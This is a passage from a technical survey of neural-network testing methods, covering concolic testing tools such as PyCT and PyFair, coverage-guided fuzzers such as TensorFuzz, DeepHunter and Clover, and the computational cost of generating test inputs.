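The baseline may have been weak, though. Its success count stopped rising towards the end of the 900 seconds, and Hong and colleagues suggest that it had reached its query limit or become stuck. They also do not say whether it worked on the same coordinate as PyCT.

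A success here means any change from the network's original label. Hong and colleagues kept images that the network already misclassified and do not report the networks' accuracy, so an unknown number of the 300 successes are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, and some may change a wrong label to the right one. The input model is unusually safe because changing one colour value in one pixel cannot change what a photograph shows, so if the label changes, at least one of the network's two answers must be wrong.

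### Trying all 256 values

An ordinary image file stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, so a tester could try every value of the free coordinate with 256 normal runs of the network. If the label never changed, that would prove that no ordinary image differing only in that coordinate gets a different label. Hong and colleagues do not make this comparison.

PyCT treats the coordinate as continuous, so it might find a change that falls between two of the 256 levels, which an ordinary image file could not store. A tester could try all 256 values at each of the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image in 786,432 runs. At 1,000 images per second, a modest rate for a graphics card, this would take about 13 minutes, which is less than PyCT's time limit for a single coordinate.

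In the closest test that Hong and colleagues report, they used random values at a coordinate chosen with SHAP. This changed the label in 1% to 5% of 100 tests on the two-layer Transformer, and they conclude that PyCT's advantage comes mainly from the solver and the ordering. But if each test used only one random value, the result is little evidence of what trying all 256 would achieve. PyCT changed up to 60 of the 100 labels on this network. On that assumption, the random results suggest that for those images, about 2% to 8% of the coordinate's range changes the label, or roughly 4 to 21 of the 256 values. Trying all 256 would probably find many of the same failures.

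A solver has a clearer advantage when several coordinates are free. Eight coordinates have about $10^{19}$ combinations of values, far too many to try. But the main experiments left only one coordinate free, so they do not show whether PyCT can use that advantage on large networks.

### How much influence adds

Hong and colleagues compared different orders on the two-layer Transformer, with the same images and the same free coordinates. The time limit was 1,800 seconds per image, which explains why PyCT has 60 successes here and 54 in the main comparison.

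| Order of the queue | Successes out of 100 | Median time | Median path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 56 | 467.7 s | 746 |
| Influence only ($\alpha = 0$) | 40 | 1,800.1 s | 1,029 |
| Influence and path length ($\alpha = 0.6$) | 60 | 230.1 s | 285 |
| Path length only ($\alpha = 1$) | 60 | 238.5 s | 258 |

Hong and colleagues emphasise that their combined order halves the median time and raises successes from 56 to 60, but almost all of this improvement comes from trying short paths first. Ordering by path length alone also achieves 60 successes and is only 8 seconds slower at the median, while ordering by influence alone does worse than the plain queue.

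Even the 8-second saving may not be real, because the reported times exclude the SHAP calculation, which Hong and colleagues did not time. Choosing the free coordinate requires SHAP values only for the input, while ordering the branches requires influence estimates for every layer. If the extra estimates take more than a few seconds per image, ordering by path length alone is faster. The setting of 0.6 also came from trials on the same images, which slightly favours the combined order.

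Results were mixed in the earlier version of the study, which used pictures of clothing for its Transformers. On a one-layer Transformer, ordering by influence changed 67 labels and the plain queue changed 65. On a two-layer Transformer, some formulas exceeded a gigabyte, so the researchers tried two variants. One solved formulas from earlier layers first, and the other skipped formulas that took too long to build. They changed 8 and 7 labels out of 29, fewer than the plain queue's 11. Ordering by influence helped most on the small digit network, where it raised successes from 15 to 39. That comparison did not test ordering by path length alone, so shorter paths may again explain part of the gain.

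A tester who uses PyCT should therefore start with path length alone, because it needs no background images or SHAP values for hidden neurons. SHAP seems more useful for choosing the free pixels, where Yu and colleagues found a large benefit.

### Fairness testing

The same approach can test whether a network treats people differently because of a protected attribute such as race or gender. Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, look for two inputs that differ only in protected attributes but receive different labels. The tester does not need to know which label is correct, because the fairness rule requires only that the two labels match.

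In the paper's toy example, a person has the attributes (0, 5), the first of which is protected. PyCT lets that attribute vary and finds that (6, 5) changes the label from 0 to 1. For one person and an attribute with only a few values, trying each value would be simpler than using a solver.

Their extended tool, PyFair, searches over all people at once. It joins two copies of the network into a dual network, which takes the protected attributes $p$ of one person, the protected attributes $p'$ of another, and the attributes $n$ that they share. If $W_P$ and $W_N$ are the parts of the original first-layer weights that apply to protected and other attributes, the new first layer has the weights

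$$\begin{bmatrix} W_P & W_N & 0 \\ 0 & W_N & W_P \end{bmatrix}$$

The later layers of the two copies run side by side, and the dual network outputs 1 if the copies' labels differ. An input that produces 1 is therefore a pair of people whom the network treats unequally.

In principle, this construction can also prove fairness. If the formulas describe the network exactly and PyFair explores every possible path without finding an output of 1, no unequal pair exists among the permitted inputs. ReLU networks often allow exact formulas, but the dual network has twice as many neurons, which squares the maximum number of activation patterns. Huang, Hong and Yu report that the number of paths and the cost of solving limit full verification in practice, and they count timed-out runs as inconclusive. The search still found unequal pairs in some networks where Fairify, a constraint-based fairness checker,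 reported none, and in networks retrained to reduce bias.

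## Fuzzing with coverage feedback

A fuzzer can run the network on thousands of altered inputs in the minutes a concolic tool can take to solve for a single new one. A fuzzer needs only the values of some neurons, not a formula for the network, so it also works on architectures that are awkward to translate into constraints.

### The loop

```text
queue    = all seeds, each stored with itself as its original seed
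covered  = coverage of the seeds
failures = empty list

while time remains:
    x, seed = pick an entry from queue
    y = mutate(x)
    y = bring y back within the radius of seed
    label, activations = run the network on y
    if label differs from the label of seed:
        add (y, seed) to failures
    if activations add to covered:
        add (y, seed) to queue
        update covered
```

The fuzzer stores the original seed with each queue entry because it uses the seed to check the distance limit and apply the oracle. It can mutate a queued mutant again, so changes accumulate over generations, which doesn't happen when a tester only adds fresh noise to the seeds.

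The pseudocode adds a failing input to the queue if it increases coverage. *DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) records failing inputs but does not mutate them again. A slightly altered copy of a failing image often fails too, so mutating failures can fill the results with variants of one fault. But DeepHunter's search misses any inputs it could reach only by mutating a failing one.

### Picking an input

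TensorFuzz can pick from the queue at random, which Odena and Goodfellow found acceptable. They settled on a faster rule that favours recent additions. If input $k$ joined the queue at time $t_k$, the probability of picking it is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{t_k}}{\sum_j e^{t_j}}$$

If one input joins the queue per unit of time and the queue is long, the newest input gets about 63% of the picks and the newest three together get 95%. The search therefore follows one line of descent for a while and soon neglects the older seeds. This is sensible if each gain in coverage makes the next one easier, but a tester who wants failures from many different seeds may prefer the random rule.

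DeepHunter favours inputs that it has used least. It handles images in batches, and the probability of selecting a batch $B$ that it has already fuzzed $f(B)$ times is

$$P(B) = \begin{cases} 1 - f(B)/\gamma & \text{if } f(B) < (1 - p_{\min})\,\gamma \\ p_{\min} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $\gamma = 20$ and $p_{\min} = 0.1$, for example, a new batch has a probability of 1, a batch used ten times has 0.5, and one used 18 times or more has 0.1, so old batches can still be chosen.

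Within a batch, DeepHunter gives more mutations to images that have more room left to change. It estimates this room by adding up the brightness change allowed across all pixels and subtracting the change already made. If each of 784 pixels may change by up to 51 brightness levels out of 255, an unmutated digit image has 39,984 levels of room. A mutant whose pixels have changed by 30 levels on average has 16,464 left, so it gets fewer mutations.

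### Changing it

The simplest mutation is random noise, which TensorFuzz adds to images. For text, TensorFuzz deletes, inserts or replaces one character at random. Noise requires no knowledge of the network, but it has little effect on any particular neuron. Suppose a neuron gives all 784 pixels of a digit image weights of the same size $w$, some positive and some negative. If every pixel moves by 0.1 in the direction that raises the neuron's sum, the sum rises by $78.4\,w$. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the sum typically changes by only $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} \times w = 2.8\,w$.

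DLFuzz avoids this cancellation by following a gradient, which gives the direction in which each pixel should move. Its objective combines changing the label with raising neuron coverage:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i(x) \;-\; c(x) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{m} n_j(x)$$

Here $c(x)$ is the network's confidence in the seed's label, the $c_i(x)$ are its confidence in the strongest rival labels, and the $n_j(x)$ are the outputs of the neurons DLFuzz is meant to activate. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the neuron part counts relative to the label part. If brightening a pixel raises the label part at a rate of 0.3 but lowers the neuron part at a rate of 0.1, DLFuzz brightens the pixel when $\lambda = 1$ and darkens it when $\lambda = 4$.

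DLFuzz's objective already includes the label, so it could find failures even if the neuron term contributed nothing. Running it with $\lambda = 0$ would show how much that term adds. A ReLU neuron that is off has a flat output, so its gradient is zero. The gradient can therefore help only with neurons that are on but below the coverage threshold, unless the tool uses the sum before the ReLU.

*Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes ADAPT, a later coverage-guided fuzzer that learns which neurons to target as it runs. ADAPT represents each neuron by a list of features, such as whether its output is in the top 10–20% on the current input. It scores the neurons with a random set of weights on these features and changes the image to affect the ten highest-scoring neurons. It then keeps the sets of weights that led to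 new coverage, recombines them and adds a little noise to make the next generation.

DeepHunter uses image transformations instead of gradients. Four change pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise), and four are affine transformations, which move pixels (shifting, scaling, shearing and rotation).

### Staying within the limit

Take a pixel that is 0.50 in the seed, with an L-infinity radius of 0.10. A mutation proposes 0.67. The permitted range is 0.40 to 0.60, so the fuzzer sets the pixel to 0.60. For a seed $s$, a radius $r$ and a proposed input $y$, the rule for each pixel is

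$$y_i \leftarrow \min\big(\max(y_i,\; s_i - r),\; s_i + r\big)$$

and the fuzzer then applies the same rule with 0 and 1 as the limits.

Suppose that this mutant enters the queue and the next mutation would set the pixel to 0.72. If the fuzzer measures from the original seed, the pixel stays at 0.60. If it measures from the parent, the permitted range is 0.50 to 0.70, so the pixel moves to 0.70. Three more such steps turn it white, although no single step exceeds 0.10. After $n$ generations, a pixel can be $n \times r$ from its value in the seed.

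Even when mutations are random, an image has so many pixels that some are likely to move in the same direction every time. Suppose each of 784 mid-grey pixels moves up or down by 0.10 at random in every generation. A given pixel has a 1 in 16 chance of moving in the same direction five times, so after five generations about 49 pixels would be pure black or white. The image would then be at an L-infinity distance of 0.50 from its seed, five times the intended limit.

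TensorFuzz has two versions of its noise mutation. One limits only the noise added at each step, so mutants can drift any distance from the original seed. The other prevents this by limiting their total distance from that seed.

A fuzzer can also reject a mutant that exceeds the limit instead of clipping it. Rejection is impractical for noise on individual pixels. If the noise is uniform between −0.20 and 0.20 and the radius is 0.10, each pixel has an even chance of staying within the limit, so the chance that all 784 do is $2^{-784}$. Rejection makes more sense for changes to the whole image, since clipping a rotated digit pixel by pixel would leave a blurred mixture of the original and rotated digits.

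DeepHunter rejects a mutant that changes the image too much and tries again, up to a set number of times. A mutant passes if the fraction of pixels changed is below $\alpha$, however large the changes are, or if every pixel has changed by less than a fraction $\beta$ of the full brightness range. With $\alpha = 0.02$, for instance, up to 15 pixels of a digit image could change from black to white.

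Comparing pixels with the seed makes little sense after a rotation or a shift, so DeepHunter allows only one affine transformation in each line of descent and compares later mutants with a reference image that includes it. Xie and colleagues' definition and algorithm differ on what this reference is. In the algorithm, it is the original seed with only the affine transformation applied, so earlier changes in brightness still count towards the limit. In the definition, it is the mutant just after the transformation, so those changes no longer count. Under the definition, with $\beta = 0.10$, a pixel that starts at 0.50 could reach almost 0.70. Anyone who reimplements the tool should follow the algorithm.

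### Deciding what is new

TensorFuzz's criterion requires comparing a mutant's activations with every stored vector. This becomes slow as the queue grows, so Odena and Goodfellow use a library for approximate nearest neighbours. Such a search can miss the closest vector and return one farther away, so that the fuzzer keeps an input that is not new. They also suggest a faster check, a distance-sensitive Bloom filter, which would sometimes discard a new input.

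Some networks give slightly different activations when they process the same input twice, because of random operations or the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers. TensorFuzz does not correct for this, so it may store the same input twice.

DeepHunter divides each neuron's values into buckets and counts a mutant as adding nothing if all its values fall in buckets that earlier tests have reached. The bucketing idea comes from AFL's coarse hit counts. But DeepHunter keeps or discards whole batches, so an image that adds nothing can survive because another image in its batch reaches a new bucket.

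### Faults that random search missed

Odena and Goodfellow compared TensorFuzz with random search in three experiments. In the first, they looked for numerical errors in a digit classifier that they had trained with a deliberately careless loss formula, which could produce NaN ("not a number"). The network reached 98% accuracy, and no image in the dataset triggered the error. In each of ten runs, TensorFuzz found an input that triggered it, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each.

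Finding NaNs is a good task for a fuzzer. A NaN is an error whatever the image shows, so the oracle needs no label. Gradients are little help because there is no obvious way to measure how close an ordinary number is to NaN. TensorFuzz succeeded ten times and random search never did, a difference far too large to be chance. But Odena and Goodfellow do not say whether random search could build on its own earlier mutants. If it could not, TensorFuzz may have done better partly because its changes accumulated, regardless of which inputs the coverage check kept.

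The second experiment concerned quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and computation. It compared another digit classifier, trained with 32-bit numbers, with a copy whose weights and activations were truncated to 16 bits. The two agreed on all 10,000 test images. TensorFuzz then searched an L-infinity ball of radius 0.4 around test images, using only the 32-bit network's activations as coverage, and found a disagreement for about 70% of the images tried. Random search found no new disagreements with the same number of mutations.

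This is differential testing, so the disagreements count as failures without any labelling. Truncation changes the outputs only slightly, so most of these inputs probably lie where the 32-bit network gives two labels almost equal scores. The 70% may therefore depend more on how many digits have such a point within 0.4 than on how much damage quantisation does.

The third experiment tested a small LSTM language model trained on Shakespeare to write text one character at a time. TensorFuzz mutated the opening text and used the model's hidden state after reading it as coverage. Odena and Goodfellow wanted the model to avoid repeating a word too many times in a row and to avoid ten blacklisted words. In 24 hours, TensorFuzz made the model write six of the ten words, compared with one for random search. Both methods also found repetitions. Each method ran only once, so the difference in blacklisted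 words is weaker evidence than the results of the ten runs on numerical errors.

### Six criteria on seven networks

Xie and colleagues used DeepHunter to compare coverage criteria on a much larger scale. They tested three networks for handwritten digits, two for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet, the largest with 94,059 neurons. Each run had 24 hours and started from 1,000 correctly classified images, or 500 for ImageNet. Besides four criteria already described, they used top-$k$ and bottom-$k$ coverage, which measure the share of neurons that rank among the $k$ most or least active in their layer for at least one test input.

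| Criterion guiding the search | Average coverage: seeds | Average coverage: after fuzzing | Failures: 3 digit networks | Failures: 4 larger networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 28.3% | 33.9% | 14,500 | 5,000 |
| k-multisection | 28.8% | 75.8% | 2,400 | 32,200 |
| Boundary | 0.4% | 10.8% | 12,700 | 36,300 |
| Boundary, upper end only | 0.2% | 12.3% | 14,600 | 34,800 |
| Top-k | 41.4% | 45.6% | 10,300 | 39,200 |
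| Bottom-k | 28.2% | 32.2% | 16,300 | 37,900 |

Coverage rose the most with k-multisection, but this criterion found the fewest failures on the digit networks. Bottom-k coverage rose by only four percentage points but led to the most failures overall. Neuron coverage found six times as many failures as k-multisection on the digit networks but less than a sixth as many on the larger ones, so a ranking of the criteria on small networks would have been a poor predictor of their ranking on larger ones.

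Neuron coverage led to no failures on ResNet-20, a CIFAR-10 network, and the reason may explain some of these differences. After 24 batches, no mutant could raise coverage further, so the queue stopped growing. Every later mutant was a single transformation away from an existing batch, and Xie and colleagues' cautious settings made a single transformation too small to change a label. A criterion that accepts more mutants lets larger changes build up, so it can produce more failures even if it is no better at identifying interesting behaviour.

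Xie and colleagues do not compare their fuzzer with random mutation without feedback. They compare the final coverage only with that of the seeds, and adding tests can never lower coverage. To separate the effect of feedback from the effect of adding tests, they would have needed a fuzzer that accepts mutants at the same rate but chooses them at random.

They also ran the generated tests on three versions of five of the networks, saved at successive stages of training. All three versions classified the seeds correctly. On tests that the final version classified correctly, the middle version was more accurate than the earliest in all 30 combinations of network and criterion. On LeNet-5 with boundary coverage, for example, the middle version scored 96.9% and the earliest 88.4%, compared with 98.9% and 98.3% on the ordinary test images. The generated tests widened the gap, but ordinary accuracy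 already ranked the versions in the same order.

DeepHunter's tests also exposed disagreements after quantisation, but truncating more weights to 16 bits did not always cause more of them. With top-k coverage on ResNet-50, a large ImageNet network, truncating 1% of the weights caused 22 disagreements, truncating half caused 58,796 and truncating all caused 58,747. Xie and colleagues suggest that some rounding errors cancel each other. A developer who truncates only some weights should therefore test that exact version, because it may produce more disagreements than the fully truncated network.

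### Planning a sequence of mutations

TensorFuzz and DeepHunter choose each mutation at random. *DeepSmartFuzzer* (Demir, Eniser and Sen, 2019) instead searches for a sequence of mutations that raises coverage as much as possible. It divides the image into a 3-by-3 grid, and each mutation changes the contrast of one region, changes its brightness or blurs it. If each type of change has one fixed strength, there are 27 possible mutations and about 530,000 sequences of four mutations.

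To search these sequences, they use Monte Carlo tree search, a method developed for games such as Go. Every choice of region or mutation is a node in a tree. The tool follows the tree downwards, adds a node, tries a random continuation, and credits the resulting rise in coverage to every node on the way. When several choices are available, it takes the one with the largest value of

$$v + e\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

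where $v$ is the average rise in coverage after that choice, $n$ is the number of times the tool has tried it, $N$ is the number of visits to the parent node, and $e$ sets how much the tool explores. Suppose that the parent has 25 visits and $e$ is 0.5. A region tried ten times with an average gain of 0.3 scores 0.58, while one tried twice with an average gain of 0.1 scores 0.73. The tool tries the second region again, because two attempts are too few to dismiss it.

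Demir and colleagues compared their tool with TensorFuzz and with their own reimplementation of DeepHunter, whose code was not public. They used three digit networks and one CIFAR-10 network, set each tool to generate about 1,000 tests that raised coverage, and repeated every run three times. The table gives the average rise in coverage, measured in percentage points for the first two criteria and in newly covered activation vectors for TensorFuzz's criterion.

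| Network | k-multisection: DeepHunter | k-multisection: DeepSmartFuzzer | Boundary: DeepHunter | Boundary: DeepSmartFuzzer | TensorFuzz's criterion: DeepHunter | TensorFuzz's criterion: DeepSmartFuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 35.4 | 41.7 | 29 | 205 |
| LeNet-4 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 13.2 | 11.5 | 20 | 64 |
| LeNet-5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 | 7.8 | 19 | 76 |
| CIFAR-10 network | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 16 | 42 |

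Tree search clearly helps with TensorFuzz's criterion, but only modestly with the other two. TensorFuzz itself did worst in almost every test and often found no useful mutant within its two hours.

Demir and colleagues gave the tools similar targets for the number of tests but not equal time. When a tool was still making progress at the two-hour limit, they extended the limit to as much as 24 hours. With k-multisection on LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, DeepSmartFuzzer needed an extension and DeepHunter did not. The results therefore show that planning produces more coverage per test, which is useful when people have to inspect the tests, but not that it produces more per hour. The comparison also has no random baseline without feedback.

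On LeNet-1, about 17% of DeepSmartFuzzer's tests were adversarial with k-multisection coverage and about 6% with boundary coverage. DeepHunter had the opposite ranking on LeNet-1, with 1,100 failures for k-multisection coverage and 6,700 for boundary coverage in a 24-hour run. A share of tests is not directly comparable to a count of failures, but the reversal is another reason not to expect one criterion to be best for every fuzzer.

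### Learning from similar seeds

Clover, the fuzzer that Wang and colleagues introduce, drops neuron coverage as its guide. Its purpose is to find failures that make a network more robust when added to its training data. It prefers a failure whose neighbours get the same wrong label, on the reasoning that retraining on it will then also correct them. Wang and colleagues call the measure contextual confidence. For a failing input $t$ that the network gives the wrong label $v$, it is the network's average probability for $v$ over $k$ slightly altered copies:

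$$CC(t) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} P_v(t + \Omega_i)$$

where each $\Omega_i$ is a small random change. If three copies give probabilities of 0.90, 0.11 and 0.70, the contextual confidence is 0.57. The experiments use 20 copies, with changes of up to 0.01 per pixel.

Clover also reuses successful changes. Suppose that it has already turned several images of cats into failures that the network labels "dog". For another cat whose best failure so far also has the label "dog", it proceeds as follows:

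1. Take the change that worked best on one of the other cats and add it to the change that has worked best on this one.
2. Add the gradient, apply the total to the original seed and clip the result to the L-infinity ball, which has a radius of 0.05 in the main experiments.
3. Take five small steps along the gradient, still within the ball.
4. If the label is wrong, save the input. If its contextual confidence is also the highest so far for this seed, use its change as the new starting point.

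Seeds that have improved more often than average get more attempts in later rounds. DeepHunter does almost the reverse, favouring the batches it has used least.

Wang and colleagues tested Clover on four networks, trained on clothing images, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each fuzzer started from 18,000 training images and ran for half an hour to five hours. The researchers then retrained each network on its original data plus 1,000 to 6,000 of the failures the fuzzer had found, and measured its accuracy on 20,000 adversarial examples from two standard gradient attacks. With five hours and 6,000 failures, accuracy rose by an average of 69.5 percentage points with Clover, 46.9 with RobOT, which uses the network's loss to guide its search, and 41.8 with ADAPT. Clover came first in all 64 combinations of network, time and number of failures.

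A looser distance limit does not explain this, because Clover's failures were on average about as close to their seeds as the other tools' were, or closer. But the evaluation may have favoured Clover, because Clover uses the same objective as one of the two attacks that produced the evaluation examples.

Most of the advantage comes from preferring failures with high contextual confidence. When Wang and colleagues reversed this preference and favoured the lowest values, the average gain after five hours fell from 55.9 to 34.7 points, about the same as RobOT's 35.8. Reusing changes helps much less. When they removed the changes learned from similar seeds, along with the seed's own best change, the average gain fell only to 51.3 points.

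Wang and colleagues included a random baseline for selecting failures but not for generating them. From the same pool, the failures Clover selected improved the network more than randomly selected ones in all 84 comparisons. The better of RobOT's selection methods beat random selection in only 39.

A network can still have failures when a fuzzer finds none. Wang and colleagues ran RobOT and ADAPT on a CIFAR-10 network already trained to resist attacks, and neither found a failure in five hours, or in 24 hours with the radius doubled. Clover found more than 5,000 failures in the same network in five hours.

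### Signs that the search has gone wrong

A queue can fill with near-duplicates if the coverage check is too fine. The clearest sign is that most mutants enter the queue. Demir and colleagues found that TensorFuzz's original distance threshold counted every little mutation as new on their networks, so they chose a larger threshold for each network. With the larger thresholds, TensorFuzz's own noise mutations added at most one or two inputs in two hours, which shows that a threshold can also be too strict for the mutations in use. A short trial run is enough to check for either problem. The tester can raise the threshold or use wider buckets if nearly every mutant enters the queue. A finer check or stronger mutations should help if almost none does.

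Coverage can also keep rising while the fuzzer finds few new failures. On LeNet-4, DeepHunter raised k-multisection coverage from 21.9% to 75.9% but found only 600 failures, compared with 4,500 in the run that raised bottom-k coverage from 27.2% to 31.1%. The tester can notice this during a run by plotting coverage and the number of failures over time on the same graph. If only coverage is rising, trying another criterion for part of the remaining time takes little effort.

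A large number of failures may come from very few seeds. In Wang and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-100, the 6,000 failures selected from ADAPT's output came from only 672 seeds, or about nine per seed. RobOT's came from 2,104 seeds and Clover's from 6,000, largely because Clover selects one failure from each seed before it takes a second from any. DeepHunter's largest count in the comparison of criteria, 16,600 failures on MobileNet, came from 500 seeds, an average of 33 each. Reports should therefore give the number of seeds with at least one failure next to the total. Wang and colleagues also count distinct pairs of seed and wrong label. If the network labels 50 mutants of the same cat image as dogs, those failures count as one pair, and a mutant of that image labeled as a frog adds a second.

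## What each test input costs

A random mutation takes a fraction of a millisecond, while a solver call can take anywhere from half a second to many minutes. But mutation's speed helps little if the tester discards almost all the mutated inputs, so a fair comparison uses the time spent per test kept in the suite.

### A cost account

Each attempt has four costs: generating the input ($g$), running the network on it ($r$), updating the coverage record ($b$) and applying the oracle ($o$), which here includes the distance check. If a share $s$ of attempts gives a valid test that exercises something new, collecting $M$ such tests takes about

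$$T = \frac{M\,(g + r + b + o)}{s}$$

One of the digit networks in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* has hidden layers of 78, 62, 73 and 47 neurons. Running it once takes about 74,000 multiplications, or 0.07 milliseconds on a processor that does a billion per second. If each random mutation takes 0.1 milliseconds in all and one mutant in 1,000 adds coverage, the fuzzer needs 0.1 seconds per new test. A linear program that takes 0.9 seconds and succeeds half the time needs 1.8 seconds per new test. If only one mutant in 100,000 adds coverage later in fuzzing, the fuzzer needs 10 seconds per new test and the solver is faster.

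| Way of generating | Cost of one attempt | Why attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random mutation | a random number per pixel | most mutants exercise nothing new |
| Gradient steps | about three network runs per step | the gradient is zero behind neurons that are off |
| Linear program | 0.5 to 0.9 seconds on small digit networks | no solution with the seed's activation pattern, or none close enough |
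| SMT or global-optimisation call | seconds to minutes, or thousands of network runs | the time limit runs out, or the change is too large |

A gradient step takes about as much computation as three runs of the network, because the backward pass usually takes about twice as much as the forward pass. With five grid values per pixel, one pass of DeepConcolic's L0 search over a 784-pixel digit takes 3,920 runs, and a pass over all pairs of pixels takes 7.7 million. PyCT uses SMT solving, and its successful attempts on a small digit network took about five minutes each when 32 pixels could change.

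Some attempts can skip part of this work. DeepHunter checks a mutant's distance before running the network, so rejecting a mutant takes almost no computation. But the algorithm Xie and colleagues published tests each mutant for failure separately, then runs the survivors again as a batch to measure coverage. A reimplementation can avoid the repeated run by taking the label and the activations from the same batch.

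### When checking costs more than running

DeepConcolic's validity check compares a digit with every training image, which takes as much arithmetic as about 630 runs of the network above. This is small compared with solving a linear program, but it would be by far the largest computation in a fuzzer. Fuzzers avoid it by storing the original seed with each mutant, which reduces the check to 784 subtractions.

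The computation needed to track coverage depends on the criterion, and Ren and colleagues work out how it grows for each one. Their formulas can be applied to the small convolutional network in the DeepConcolic tutorial, which classifies pictures of clothing. The network has 26,916 hidden neurons, and one run takes about 4.4 million multiplications. Neuron coverage adds one comparison per neuron, which is less than 1% of the computation in the run.

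For k-multisection coverage, the tester must first run the whole training set through the network to find each neuron's range. For each test input, Ren and colleagues count one check per section for every neuron, or 27 million checks with 1,000 sections. A programmer can avoid most of these checks by subtracting the lower bound from the neuron's output and dividing by the section width, which gives the section number directly.

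NLC takes much more computation because it uses every pair of neurons in a layer. The clothing network's first layer has 21,632 neurons, so each test needs 234 million products, about 50 times the arithmetic of running the network. That layer's covariance matrix has 468 million entries.

Sign-sign coverage compares tests in pairs, and a suite of 1,000 tests has 499,500 pairs. DeepConcolic doesn't try to check them all, so the coverage it reports can be too low. In the tutorial, sign-sign coverage starts at 0% even with 100 starting images. Berthier and colleagues explain that an accurate count over all the starting images would take too much computation or lack a precise meaning.

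### A new program for every input

The linear program encodes one seed, one activation pattern and one requirement. If the tool moves to another seed, some neurons switch between active and inactive, so their constraints change from "the output equals the sum" to "the output is zero" or the reverse. The solution for the old seed usually violates the new constraints. The tool may also fail from one seed but succeed from another.

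If only the requirement changes and the target stays in the same layer, most of the program is the same. A solver that stays in memory could then restart from the previous solution. But the solvers in the tutorial's standard installation can't do this, because the tool writes each program to a file and starts a separate process to solve it. Berthier and colleagues expect significant gains from a solver such as CPLEX that Python can call directly.

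The clothing network shows how large these programs get. Its first convolutional layer has 26 × 26 × 32 neurons, and a pooling layer reduces them to 13 × 13 × 32 values. The second convolutional layer has 9 × 9 × 64 neurons, and another pooling layer reduces them to 4 × 4 × 64 values. After that comes an ordinary layer of 100 neurons.

In the DeepConcolic formulation given earlier, each pixel needs one variable and four constraints (two for the distance and two for the range from 0 to 1). Each earlier neuron needs two variables and three constraints. Each pooled value needs one variable and four constraints, which set it equal to one of its four inputs and keep the other three from exceeding it. The distance and the target's sum add two variables and two constraints.

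| Layer of the target neuron | Variables | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 786 | 3,138 |
| Second convolutional layer | 49,458 | 89,666 |
| Layer of 100 neurons | 60,850 | 109,314 |

This agrees with the tutorial, where typical programs for sign-sign coverage had more than 100,000 constraints. A tool could make many of these programs smaller. A neuron in the second convolutional layer depends on only a 12-by-12 patch of the image and 3,200 of the 21,632 neurons in the first layer, so a program for that neuron could leave out the rest. This helps much less for the layer of 100 neurons, because each neuron there depends on almost the whole image.

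### Measured solver times

In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun and colleagues found that individual solver calls on three small digit networks took between 0.49 and 0.94 seconds on a laptop, averaged over 100 runs. They describe the program being solved as lightweight, with complexity that grows linearly with depth. Each added neuron does add one variable, but solving time grew faster than the program's size. On the deepest network, the largest program had 35% more variables and 18% more constraints than the smallest and took 92% longer to solve.

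These times let us estimate how long a whole list of requirements would take. The network with layers of 78, 62, 73 and 47 neurons has 12,793 pairs of hidden neurons in adjacent layers. If each pair needs one successful call, sign-sign coverage would take about 2.7 hours. Keeping only the ten condition neurons with the largest weights for each decision neuron would cut this to 23 minutes.

Each test input takes much longer to generate for a convolutional network. The next table gives the tutorial's running times for the clothing network. Most are upper limits for a single run, including start-up, so the last column is only a rough guide.

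| Search | Attempts | Tests | Reported time | Time per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 search, neuron coverage | 100 | 92 | under 1 minute | up to 0.7 seconds |
| Linear program, neuron coverage, first layer only | 10 | 10 | under 15 minutes | up to 1.5 minutes |
| Linear program, sign-sign coverage | 10 | 3 | under 15 minutes, with CPLEX | up to 5 minutes |
| Gradients, relaxed sign-sign coverage | 10 | 7 | about 12 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
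| Linear program, feature coverage | 10 | 5 | within 10 minutes | up to 2 minutes |
| Linear program, feature-dependence coverage | 10 | 2 | within 1 hour, with CPLEX | up to 30 minutes |

The L0 search is the fastest, even though it runs the network thousands of times per attempt. It can run many candidates at once, and in the log it activates new neurons by changing a single pixel, so it rarely needed the slower passes over groups of pixels. It is too slow for sign-sign coverage, probably because changing one pixel is rarely enough when exactly one neuron in a layer has to switch.

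The first-layer linear programs took surprisingly long. By the count above, such a program needs only 786 variables, and slightly larger programs took about half a second on the laptop. If the run took close to 15 minutes, most of that time was spent on something other than solving a minimal program. The tool may encode the whole layer instead of only the target neuron.

Full sign-sign coverage looks impractical on this network. Each requirement met raised the reported coverage by 0.00086 percentage points, which implies about 116,000 requirements in total. The run met four. If it took the full 15 minutes, meeting them all at that pace would take about 300 days.

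A method that needs little computation can also be slow in practice. Berthier and colleagues report that an example run of DeepConcolic's experimental fuzzer takes about three hours. With the listed settings, it generates ten tests from each of two processes, so each input takes about nine minutes. Mutating an image and running a small network takes milliseconds, so either the settings or the time must be misprinted, or overhead takes up nearly all of the three hours.

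### Twelve hours against a few seconds

Sun and colleagues ran DeepConcolic on a 24-core machine with 125 GB of memory and a 12-hour limit. DeepXplore finished in seconds, although each step needs gradients from several networks (three in this comparison). Sun and colleagues don't report how much of the 12 hours DeepConcolic used, or what coverage DeepXplore would have reached with many more seeds in the same time.

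Twelve hours is enough for 48,000 consecutive solver calls of 0.9 seconds each, but only 480 consecutive attempts of 90 seconds each. This helps explain why the sign-sign and boundary experiments included only some of the neurons. Their coverage percentages describe the chosen subset, and coverage of the whole network could be quite different.

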